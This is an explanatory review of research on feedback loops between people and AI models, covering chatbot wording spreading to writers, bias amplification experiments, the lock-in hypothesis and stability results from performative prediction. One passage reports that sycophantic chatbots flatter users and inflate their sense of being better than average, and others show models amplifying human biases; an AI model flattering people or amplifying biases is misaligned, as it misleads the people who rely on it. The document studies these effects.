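# Stability When People and AI Models Adapt to Each Other

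## How people and AI models change each other

In co-adaptation, people and AI models change in response to each other over the same period. Someone who drafts reports with a chatbot may begin to write like it, or stop checking the kinds of claims it usually gets right. Meanwhile, the company behind the chatbot trains its next model on text and ratings from people who have spent months using the last one. People and models form a coupled system because each affects how the other changes next. Such a system can settle down, swing back and forth, drift away from where it started, or make an error persist, and it is hard to tell which will happen by studying only the people or only the models.

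In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) proposed a field of study for coevolution, which they define as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. They focus mainly on recommenders, the software that picks which video, product or route to show someone. The platform trains the recommender on users' choices, and the new suggestions shape their next choices. They acknowledge that librarians and television advertisements also steered people, but argue that AI has changed the degree because recommenders are present on every online platform, fit their suggestions to the individual, record what each person does next, and can be retrained with hardly any human oversight.

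Generative AI is one of the four settings they discuss, along with social media, online shopping and navigation, and its use has grown considerably since. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. Google's Gemini app has passed one billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two figures can't be meaningfully added, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people presumably use both. Still, well over a billion people now get wording and advice from a few companies' models.

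### One trip round the loop

A word can spread back and forth between people and AI models. For example, a researcher asks a chatbot to polish an abstract, and it changes "shows" to "showcases". The researcher keeps the change and posts the paper online. Some colleagues who read it start using the word too, including one or two who never use chatbots. A year later, a developer collects a new copy of the web, which includes the abstract and thousands of others polished the same way. The developer trains a new model to produce similar text, in which "showcases" is now more common than before. The new model reaches more users than the old one did, and the cycle repeats.

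Any of these steps can fail. The researcher may delete the word, the developer may filter the abstract out of the training data, or a later stage of training may undo the effect. So evidence that people pick up a model's wording is not enough to show that training carries the wording back into a model.

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to where it began. It is reinforcing if it enlarges a change and corrective if it opposes one, and a small rule can determine which. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, in which software sends officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers report the crime they find there, and those reports lead the software to send still more officers to the same districts, until the simulated map of crime no longer resembles the historical one. Ensign and colleagues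 then added a correction that made a district less likely to receive officers as its discovered crimes entered the data. This stopped the loop from reinforcing itself, though the software and the officers still influenced each other.

### The routes by which models change

The slowest route is retraining, in which developers build a new model, or continue training an old one, on newer text. Major models tend to be released months apart, and the text they are trained on is older still, so a new habit among writers may take a year or more to appear in a model. Outsiders cannot estimate this delay much more precisely. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that even for recommenders, there is no information about how often platforms retrain on users' choices.

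Tuning on ratings can be quicker, since a company can do it between major releases, perhaps within weeks. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model after its first round of training towards the answers that people rate highly. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest studying this tuning as a form of cultural selection, in which human preferences determine which of a model's behaviours persist. Earlier models may already have shaped the raters' preferences.

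Persistent memory is stored information from past interactions that affects later ones. The chatbot's software keeps notes about a user and gives them to the model when that user returns. The notes affect the model's responses from the next conversation onwards, but only for that user, and they don't change the model itself.

People's writing can also change because they switch to a different model. *Beyond Via* (2026), an analysis of wording in academic papers, compares several models and finds that they favour different words, and that newer models no longer favour some words that older ones did, such as "intricate". In one comparison, every model except GPT-5 nano strongly favoured "furthermore". The word's use in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv rose sharply but has lately come back close to its earlier trend, which could mean that more authors now use GPT-5 nano or a similar model.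 If so, a large body of writing changed because a different model became popular, without the authors having learned to write differently.

### The routes by which people change

People can start imitating a chatbot's word choices within minutes. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people played a short picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used, for example, "mug" where it could have used "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud and still tended to use the chatbot's words. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The whole test took place in one session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

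Beliefs can also shift in a single conversation. People sometimes change their behaviour merely because they think a model is learning from them. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes a study at Washington University in St. Louis that used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Participants who believed their choices would train an AI system rejected unfair offers more often, at their own expense, because they wanted to teach it fairness. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved. User data may therefore not be a neutral record of what people want, since people can act differently when they believe a model will learn from their choices.

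Skill should change more slowly, over months or years, because it depends on practice. A programmer who hands all debugging to a model gets less practice, while one who studies the model's fixes may improve.

People can also avoid a model's language instead of imitating it. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing" had become more frequent after ChatGPT's release. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified such words as signs of chatbot use, and their frequency began to fall in April. Leiter and colleagues had attributed the decline to a new model, GPT-4o, but Geng and Trotta argue that a decline caused by GPT-4o would have started later, because the model came out only in May. The dates support this argument, at least for the start of the decline.

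Geng and Trotta also found that "significant", another word that ChatGPT overuses, kept on rising. It is too ordinary to make a reader suspicious, and the paper that had pointed it out drew less attention. People seem to correct only the overuse they notice. Avoiding the telltale words probably doesn't mean that authors stopped using chatbots. When Geng and Trotta told a model to leave out four of these words while revising abstracts, the words became rarer but did not vanish, and the rest of the text was still machine-edited.

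People can react to a model within minutes or weeks, but changes in their behavior will take months to affect the model. By the time a new model reflects what people wrote last year, they may be writing differently.

### An illustration with two numbers

A toy example makes the terms used for such systems exact. The numbers are invented. Suppose that people's typical estimate of some quantity is 0 and a model's is 10. In each round people move a tenth of the gap towards the model, and the model, through retraining, moves three tenths of the gap towards people:

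new people = people + 0.1 × (model − people)

new model = model + 0.3 × (people − model)

| Round | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 4.12 | 2.16 |

By the tenth round the gap is about 0.06, and both are approaching 2.5. The model moves three times as fast as people do, so people's starting point of 0 counts three times as much as the model's starting point of 10. They therefore meet at three quarters of 0 plus one quarter of 10.

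Gain is how much a change is multiplied in one trip round the loop. The gap's gain in this example is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. Because this is between −1 and 1, the gap shrinks toward zero. Damping is whatever makes a disturbance fade, and here it comes from each side's pull on the other. Responding too strongly can make the system unstable. If each side moved by 1.2 times the gap, it would overshoot the other and the gain would be −1.4, so the gap would change sign and grow every round.

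An equilibrium is a state that the system stays in if nothing disturbs it, and it is stable if the system returns there after a small disturbance. At 2.5 the two sides agree, so neither moves, and the same is true at 4 or −30. If both numbers rise by 1, they stay 1 higher, because the gain on their shared level is exactly 1 and the disturbance doesn't shrink.

Random events, such as a fashion or a misleading news story, can also shift people's estimate. If a random shock, up or down with a typical size of 1, hits that estimate each round, the gap between people and model stays small, typically about 1.25, however long the process runs. But each shock permanently moves the shared level by three quarters of the shock's size, so the level wanders. It is typically 7.5 away from where it began after 100 rounds and 15 away after 400. This slow movement of the shared level, while people and model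 remain close to each other, is called drift. Someone who only compared the model's answers with people's opinions would see steady agreement and no sign of trouble.

An anchor, which is a source of correction that the loop does not change, such as a measurement of the world, stops the wandering. Suppose the true value is 6, and people check it and also move a tenth of the way towards it each round. Without random shocks, both sides end up at 6 wherever they started. With the same shocks as before, people's estimate typically stays about 2 away from the truth, whether after 100 rounds or 10,000. The model never uses the measurement directly and is corrected only by following people, so this result depends on how much people check. If they move only a hundredth of the way towards the true value each round, the typical error grows to about 6.

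Agreement between people and models is one kind of stability, and tracking the world is another. People and models can agree with each other without tracking the world at all. Matters of taste or style may have no true value to track, so the question there is whether anyone minds how the shared level changes.

It is unclear what counts as an anchor in practice. Researchers had supposed that ordinary human language would serve as one for AI models and would partly contain model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that follows when developers repeatedly train models on earlier models' output. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent anchor, because people now use the models' wording even when they speak without assistance. This is a strong conclusion to draw from changes in a limited set of words. Human language that has changed a little can still serve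 as an anchor for most purposes, so the practical question is how much it has changed, and in which subjects.

### Why one conversation is not enough to judge by

The toy example treats "people" as one number. The real ecosystem of users, models, shared text and institutions has effects that don't appear in any single exchange. Pedreschi and colleagues separate outcomes for individuals, for items such as posts or products, for the model, and for the system as a whole, and their cases show how much these outcomes can differ.

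In 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey with narrow, hilly streets. So many came that residents could not get out of their driveways, even though the advice made sense for each individual driver. Cornacchia and colleagues, whose work Pedreschi and colleagues cite, found a similar effect in a traffic simulator, where navigation services could increase travel times and carbon dioxide emissions once the share of drivers using them passed a threshold. The simulated results depend on the simulator's assumptions, but the traffic in Leonia was real, and a study of one driver using one phone would not have predicted it.

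Shopping recommenders that suggest what other buyers of the same item also bought may widen the range of things each customer buys while concentrating overall sales on fewer products. Suppose ten readers each buy a different book, and then all buy the same two bestsellers because a recommender suggested them. Each reader has now bought three titles instead of one, but the two bestsellers account for twenty of the thirty sales. A chatbot that offers many writers the same good idea could have a similar effect.

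Chatbots can also influence people who never use them. Yakura and colleagues point out that chatbots act as hubs, with many users connected to very few systems, which is closer to early broadcasting than to people talking among themselves. They illustrate this with a simulated network of speakers who copy one another's words, plus one source that always uses the same word. The word spread much further when the source was at a hub than when the same kind of source was at a random spot, and it reached speakers with no direct link to the hub. The simulation models copying and does not measure actual chatbots, but it shows a problem with comparing a chatbot's users to non-users, which is the obvious way to test its effect. The comparison will understate the effect if the non-users have been picking up the chatbot's habits from their friends.

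Pedreschi and colleagues write that to follow the loop properly, researchers need to know what the system suggested at every turn, how people reacted, and how the platform retrained on those reactions. The companies own most of this data and seldom release it. Without it, nobody outside the companies can replace the toy example's rates of one tenth and three tenths with measured ones.

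## The view that the loop amplifies errors and fixes them in place

Some researchers expect the loop to amplify people's mistakes and then keep them from being corrected. On this view, models exaggerate the biases in their training data, users adopt the exaggerated biases, and retraining passes them on. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) claims that biases compound across generations, so each new model is more biased than the last.

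The same paper cites studies in which models were more biased than the people who produced the data, and describes biases that the data probably can't explain, such as models' preference for text written by other language models. This evidence counts against the objection that models merely reproduce the biases in their data, so that cleaner data would remove them. The paper also reports that many biases have grown from one generation of models to the next. A reinforcing loop could explain that growth, but so could changes in how developers build models, so it doesn't show that the bias passed through people.

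An error that grows may also become hard to remove, even after someone points it out. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop makes people more confident as well as more alike. The result could be lock-in, in which a belief becomes so dominant in a population that contrary evidence no longer shifts it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a builder thinks a roof repair takes ten days, and says so while using a chatbot. The chatbot's developer trains the next version on her conversations and many others. Later she asks the chatbot how long the repair takes, and it answers ten days. She treats this as a second opinion and becomes more confident, although the answer came partly from what she had said earlier. Next time she states the estimate more firmly, and the developer trains on that too.

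Qiu and colleagues think both sides make this mistake. In their view, users regard the chatbot as an objective third party, and developers treat users' ratings as if the model had not influenced them. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) offers some support for the claim about users. It describes experiments in which people judged flattering chatbots to be unbiased and disagreeable ones to be highly biased. People who judge chatbots this way would not discount a chatbot's opinion when it only repeats their own.

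The formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each measures it every round, with independent random errors. Each person has a private estimate, which is the average of their own measurements, and a combined belief, which also takes into account the AI's last report. The AI sees only the combined beliefs. It merges them with its own evidence and reports the result to everyone. People don't talk to each other.

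In this model, confidence means precision, which is one divided by the variance of a belief. Each independent measurement of equal quality adds the same amount of precision, so someone with twenty measurements has twice the precision of someone with ten. The correct way to combine two independent sources is to average their estimates, weighted by precision, and add the precisions. Everyone in the model follows this rule, and their only mistake is applying it to sources that are not independent.

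Before adding a source's precision to their own, listeners multiply it by a trust weight. A weight of 0 means ignoring the source, 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value, and anything above 1 means trusting it more than oneself. The AI gives each person the weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI the weight λ₂. With three people, the trust matrix looks like this, where each row is a listener and each column a source:

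| | AI | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Person 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Confidence then grows by two rules:

AI's new precision = its own evidence + λ₁ × (the sum of people's precisions)

each person's new precision = their own evidence + λ₂ × (the AI's precision)

When everybody holds the same piece of evidence, the AI adds up N − 1 copies of it at weight λ₁, and each person then gets the total back at weight λ₂. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies the evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, the loop's gain. Qiu and colleagues' main result is that everyone's belief approaches the truth if the gain is 1 or less, but the population locks in a false belief with probability one if it is more than 1.

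They checked this with 15 simulated runs each below, at and above the threshold. At a gain of 0.9, the beliefs converged on the true value, and at 1.1, every run settled on a wrong value. At exactly 1, the beliefs still moved toward the true value, but people became more confident than their evidence justified. The result also holds when trust differs between people and changes slowly, as long as the gain stays above 1 by some margin.

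The threshold looks low. With N = 101, there are 100 people. If both weights are 0.1, each side discounts the other's stated confidence by a factor of ten. If each person holds one unit of evidence, the AI counts 100 × 0.1 = 10 units. Each person then counts those 10 units at 0.1 and gets one unit back, as though a stranger had independently confirmed the original. The gain is exactly 1, so this case is still safe, but any increase in either weight would push it past the threshold.

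At weights of 0.11, the gain is 1.21, so evidence returns 21 per cent stronger after each two-round trip through the loop. After 100 rounds, evidence from the first round has made about 50 trips and counts almost 14,000 times, while evidence from round 80 has made only ten and counts about seven times. New measurements arrive at a constant rate, but the weight of the old ones grows with every trip. The model's equations give the first ten rounds roughly 60 per cent of the weight in the final belief, however many thousands of rounds follow. Below the threshold, evidence weakens with each trip, and the steady supply of new measurements eventually outweighs any early mistake.

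### How easily real systems would pass the threshold

The theorem must be about the combined belief failing to reach the truth above the threshold, because that is the quantity analyzed in the proof. The printed statement mistakenly refers to each person's private estimate. That estimate is the average of the person's own measurements, so the AI has no effect on it and it converges on the true value whatever the trust weights are.

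The correction also shows that the people in the model behave oddly. Above the threshold, each person's private average gets steadily closer to the truth, while their combined belief is wrong and increasingly confident. They never treat the mismatch as a reason to trust the AI less. Some real people would, at least on matters they can check for themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking works against lock-in, as do model abilities that don't come from human opinion, and they leave open how these forces compare with the loop.

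A belief also counts as "false" here if it misses the truth by any amount. In the example with weights of 0.11, the early measurements come from 100 people with independent errors, which mostly cancel. The population locks in a value that typically misses the truth by about 3 per cent of one person's usual measurement error, which hardly matters. The danger is greater when people share early errors. If a misleading news story shifted everyone's measurements by the same amount during the first ten rounds, about 60 per cent of that shift would remain in the population's belief permanently. Serious lock-in therefore requires a common source of error as well as a strong loop.

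The number of users, N, matters more than anything else in the formula. If the AI gives each person the same weight however many people there are, even tiny weights are enough to meet the condition with a million users, because N − 1 multiplies the two weights. This doesn't hold if the AI's weights on all people add up to a fixed total, as they do when it takes an average. The table shows the gain under both assumptions, with people's trust in the AI held at 0.1.

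| People | Gain if the AI gives each person 0.1 | Gain if the AI's weights on all people total 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

If the total is fixed at 1, the gain is λ₂. The population then locks in a false belief only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves, and adding users makes no difference. Qiu and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying that the condition won't automatically hold for very large N because people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. They suggest that a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends.

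Real chatbots probably fall somewhere between the two columns. One person's text barely moves a model trained on text from millions of people, which suggests that the model averages what they write. But in the theorem, confidence explodes, and a chatbot may well state a claim more firmly if a million people have made it than if a hundred have. The theorem doesn't establish how quickly that firmness grows with the number of people. Until someone measures it, we can infer little from the N = 101 example about a chatbot with a billion users.

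Fixing the total weight stops confidence from growing without limit, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an AI whose training weights on people's beliefs sum to one. Each person divides their attention between acquaintances and the AI. Beliefs always converge to a weighted average of what people knew at the start, so the consensus can be wrong if some people's knowledge gets too much weight.

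Suppose that a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and that people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Ideally the majority's information would get two thirds of the weight. In the paper's equations it gets 76 per cent even without an AI, because majority members mostly hear each other. Now suppose that everyone gives 30 per cent of their attention to an AI that draws 85 per cent of its training weight from the majority. If the AI's output moves halfway towards current beliefs each round, the majority's share rises to 81 per cent.

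Acemoglu and colleagues also find that when an AI updates faster than a certain speed, practically no choice of training weights improves the consensus across the whole range of group divisions and habits of AI use they consider. Some choices do if it updates slowly enough. The consensus in their model is permanent for a simpler reason than the one Qiu and colleagues give. People receive information only at the start, so no new information arrives later to correct the consensus.

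### A simulation with language models in place of people

Real people rarely exchange estimates with stated precisions, so Qiu and colleagues also built a version in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. Each simulated person held a short opinion on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their views. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future young generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

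In every round the authority read the group's opinions and reported one back. The simulated people, whom the prompt had told that the authority was an expert, then updated their own. GPT-4.1 scored each opinion from 0 to 1 according to where it lay between two extreme positions. On all four topics the range of opinions narrowed and the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, opinions began in two clusters with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern in eight runs with different topics and starting distributions. (They also looked for falling variety in real ChatGPT conversations, with mixed results.)

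The instructions account for some of this. The simulated people had to take an unambiguous stance in under ten words and could not call the matter a complex issue, which made it hard to stay in the middle. The authority was asked to choose from opinions that already existed in the group. The group received no new facts about population or the Supreme Court during the 200 rounds. A group that repeatedly copies its own opinions tends to converge, whether its members are language models or people.

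One of the published exchanges looks like double counting. A simulated person held that Ginsburg's decision not to retire had been "a selfish choice", and the authority replied with the same sentence. The simulated person then made the broader claim that she had failed her ideals. It justified this by saying the authority had confirmed that she put her health before her duties, but the authority had not said that. The exchange may be better evidence of how a small language model behaves than of how people respond to agreement.

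The simulation shows that such a loop can produce extreme agreement in natural language, even though no one programmed in the theorem's numerical rule. It can't show how likely that is among people, who have other sources of information and differ far more in knowledge and stubbornness than 100 copies of one model do. Simple deference to an expert, without a loop, would also make everyone agree, so isolating the loop's effect would require comparing these runs with others in which the authority's views stay fixed. Qiu and colleagues want to see what happens when the simulated people receive new evidence as well as the authority's opinion, because resistance to evidence is part of lock-in.

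### Experiments in which people learned a model's bias

The best-known evidence from real people comes from a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. This small bias came mostly from the first quarter of the session.

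Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on those 5,000 judgements. It classified 65 per cent of new sets as more sad, so a bias of 3 percentage points had grown to 15. The network could do the task, since a version trained on the correct answers was 96 per cent accurate and almost unbiased.

The exaggeration came from noise in the human answers. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers and flipped just enough of them to create a 3-point bias, it reproduced a 3-point bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it called every set sad. If the answers carry no information about the faces, the best prediction is always the more common answer, so a slight bias in the answers determines every prediction. The participants' answers, which were 63 per cent accurate, fell between those extremes.

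Next, 50 new people did the task alone and then alongside the network. In each trial with the network, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. The important measure is their first answer, because they gave it before seeing the network's. Working alone, participants had said "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the network, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average, rising from 50.7 to 61.4 per cent over six blocks of trials. They had learned the network's bias and were applying it in their own judgements.

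Human partners had no such effect. Another group learned from the original participants' answers and then judged new sets, choosing "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from the original bias. People who saw that group's answers while making their own judgements stayed at about 51 per cent. Participants changed their minds in 11 per cent of disagreements with a human, compared with 33 per cent of disagreements with the network.

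Both the network's answers and the belief that they came from an AI increased participants' bias. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network as another person, participants' bias still grew, reaching 55 per cent in the last block. When they presented the human answers as an AI's, participants' bias reached nearly the same level. People seem to learn more from a source they believe is an AI, even when its answers come from people with a slight bias.

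In this experiment, one pass through the loop multiplied the original bias by about two on average, and by almost four in the last block. The researchers never trained a second network on the later participants' judgements, so the "snowball effect" they describe is an extrapolation. Whether the bias would keep growing depends on how much the model exaggerates people's bias and how much of the model's bias people absorb. The network enlarged the bias about fivefold, so the bias would grow if people absorbed more than a fifth of the result, and they absorbed about two fifths on average. If people's judgements had been more accurate, the network would have exaggerated less and the bias could have shrunk.

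People absorbed less bias in a second task, in which 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points on average raised their own bias by only about 2 points. When 50 people worked with only that algorithm in a follow-up, their bias averaged 5 points and grew with practice. Participants also underestimated the algorithm's influence on them, which would make the problem harder to notice.

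The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that the loop can also reduce errors. An algorithm that always gave the correct answer reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants again made their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they had improved and were not just copying. The improvement was as large as the harm from the biased algorithm. People learned from both algorithms, and whether this helped or harmed their estimates depended on whether the algorithm was right.

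Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photos of financial managers, 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change. Participants were tested straight after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say that further research must establish whether such effects last.

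No independent team seems to have published a direct repeat of the faces experiment, but later work supports parts of the argument. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other language models showed a stronger bias than humans when judging people's competence from their faces. The researchers had told the models to go by instinct when uncertain, which may have enlarged the effect. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants choosing job candidates to interview followed the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations.

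In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 people, who chose character traits to describe strangers from their photographs. Recommendations that followed gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped. Recommendations that went against the stereotypes eliminated the original bias and even reversed it, but their influence was weaker. This asymmetry supports the view that the loop amplifies errors, since it suggests that a loop passes on familiar prejudices more easily than corrections to them. However, the experiments measured choices while the recommendations were on the screen, so participants may have been following them without learning anything.

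Psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested how AI advice affects people's judgments after it stops. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified tissue samples for an invented disease by whether they had more dark or light cells. Participants knew this rule, and the pair's earlier work had shown that people could apply it well unaided. An AI that made systematic mistakes helped with the first 60 samples, and participants then judged 25 more alone. In the earlier study, people had kept making the AI's mistakes at this stage, even though evidence against those mistakes was visible in every picture.

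This is closer to lock-in than anything in the faces experiment, but the error could be reduced. In the new experiments, people were less likely to acquire the bias if they were warned that AI can be wrong or biased, or told that this particular AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time. Telling them that it was right 80 per cent of the time helped less. But in the third experiment, Vicente and Matute found that even people who had been warned made more errors with the AI's help than a group that never had it.

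## The view that the loop settles down or corrects itself

In the theorem behind the lock-in hypothesis, beliefs approach the truth when the gain is 1 or less. Some theorists think that loops between models and people often settle, with the help of ordinary retraining. Their field, performative prediction, studies models that change the data on which developers later train them. It began with *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to such shifts in their data by retraining, which they regard as chasing a moving target. Perdomo and colleagues argue that retraining can settle at a point where the model fits the behaviour it causes.

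### When repeated retraining converges

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose that people would watch one video for 10 minutes on average without a model, and that each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing:

actual viewing = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

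The first model learns from data collected before its release, so it predicts 10 minutes. People then watch for 15 minutes, and the retrained model predicts 15. That prediction raises viewing to 17.5 minutes. Each step is half the size of the one before, so the prediction approaches 20. A prediction of 20 is exactly right, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and retraining no longer changes it. If each predicted minute added 1.2 minutes of viewing instead, every step would be larger than the one before.

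| Retraining round | Prediction, response of 0.5 | Prediction, response of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.99 | 321.5 |

Viewing can't grow forever, since the video ends and people need to sleep. When the equation diverges, real viewing grows until it reaches a limit that the equation leaves out.

The general result covers models with many adjustable numbers, which Perdomo and colleagues write together as θ. D(θ) is the data that people produce once a developer has released model θ, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. Each round of retraining chooses

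θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) on data from D(θₜ)

This process converges to a single resting point, wherever it starts, if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of people's behaviour: changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε units. (The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one into the other.) The curvature γ is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a large γ means that the data determine the best model firmly. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each retraining step is at most εβ/γ times as large as the previous one, so εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop's gain. For squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which a response of 0.5 satisfies and a response of 1.2 does not.

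Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the assumptions fails, there are cases in which retraining never converges. This limits how well the theorem applies to chatbots, because the loss of a large neural network doesn't have a single bowl shape with a known minimum curvature, and nobody has measured ε for a chatbot's users. The theorem does show that a feedback loop can be harmless in principle, and that whether it is depends on how strongly people respond.

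### How far from the start a settled system can be

At the resting point in the example, people watch twice as long as they would without the model. With a response of 0.9, the system would still converge, but at 100 minutes, ten times the original figure. The model's predictions would be correct, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to change anything.

Hardt shows how to recover the original figure from successive models. In the example, the first three predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5. The second step is half as large as the first, so the response must be 0.5, and the original figure, the viewing that the model didn't cause, is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. This works only if nothing else changes between rounds. Hardt notes that it fails when people's response or their underlying tastes vary over time. Both surely vary between chatbot releases.

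Retraining may not even settle where the model's errors are smallest. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. To take illustrative numbers, suppose the coin would land heads 70 per cent of the time without a model. A forecast of 50 per cent leaves that chance unchanged, and every 10 points added to the forecast raise it by 2 points. Retraining settles at a forecast of 75 per cent, which is correct. But a forecast of 83 per cent gives a slightly lower squared error, even though the real chance is then only 77 per cent. The exaggerated forecast makes the outcome less uncertain, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds to it. A developer who minimised error while accounting for the model's influence would therefore make people more predictable.

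Hardt's main result is more optimistic, since it applies even when a model influences people strongly. It assumes that the model doesn't affect some part of the outcome, such as the quality of a video, which he calls a stable signal. It also assumes that the developer adds a penalty to training that keeps predictions small. If viewing responds by 1.2 minutes to each predicted minute, a penalty that halves every new prediction makes the system settle at a prediction of 12.5 minutes. People then watch for 25 minutes, twice the prediction. Hardt accepts that the absolute numbers may be off but argues that a better video still gets a higher prediction than a worse one.

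That holds if people respond to the model equally strongly for every video, but it can fail in his extension to unequal responses. A video that people would watch for 10 minutes, with a response of 0.5, settles at 20 minutes without the penalty. One they would watch for 8 minutes, with a response of 0.7, settles at about 27 minutes and overtakes it. Something similar could happen with opinions if a chatbot influenced people more on some subjects than on others.

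Convergence can also take a long time. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90 per cent on how prominently the platform displays an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality. Repeated retraining eventually settles on quality, but each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing nine tenths of the original error takes 22 rounds. That would take about three weeks for a platform that retrains daily, but the same 22 rounds would take eleven years at two major model releases a year.

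### Sharp responses, several models and people with habits

The original theorem does not cover some abrupt responses to predictions. Suppose a school helps every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half, and the help always works. The model predicts that a pupil will drop out, the school steps in, and the pupil graduates. After retraining on that result, the model predicts graduation, the school does nothing, and the next such pupil drops out. If the model is always retrained on the latest data, it alternates between the two predictions forever. This example is simplified, but real schools do use such cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin that pupils' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff.

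Their solution is to train on the whole history of data and to choose at random which of the models produced along the way to use. They prove that this mixture becomes stable for any response by the population, however strong or abrupt, provided the learning method has "no regret". This means that its average loss over time comes to match that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. In the school example, predictions from the full history approach one half, but the pupils' outcomes keep alternating because a prediction just below one half still brings help and one just above it doesn't. The result is stable only in the sense that no other single model would have done better on the same data.

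Adding a second model can help or harm stability. Suppose one model adds 0.6 units to people's behaviour for each unit it predicts, so that the system settles at 25 instead of 10. If a second model with the same influence reaches the same people, the combined response is 1.2 and the system diverges. If each person uses only one of the two, the response stays at 0.6. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) proves that several models can converge to a single equilibrium if their influence is weak enough. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows that competing predictors of the same outcome can also become unstable, and even chaotic, when their updates are too large.

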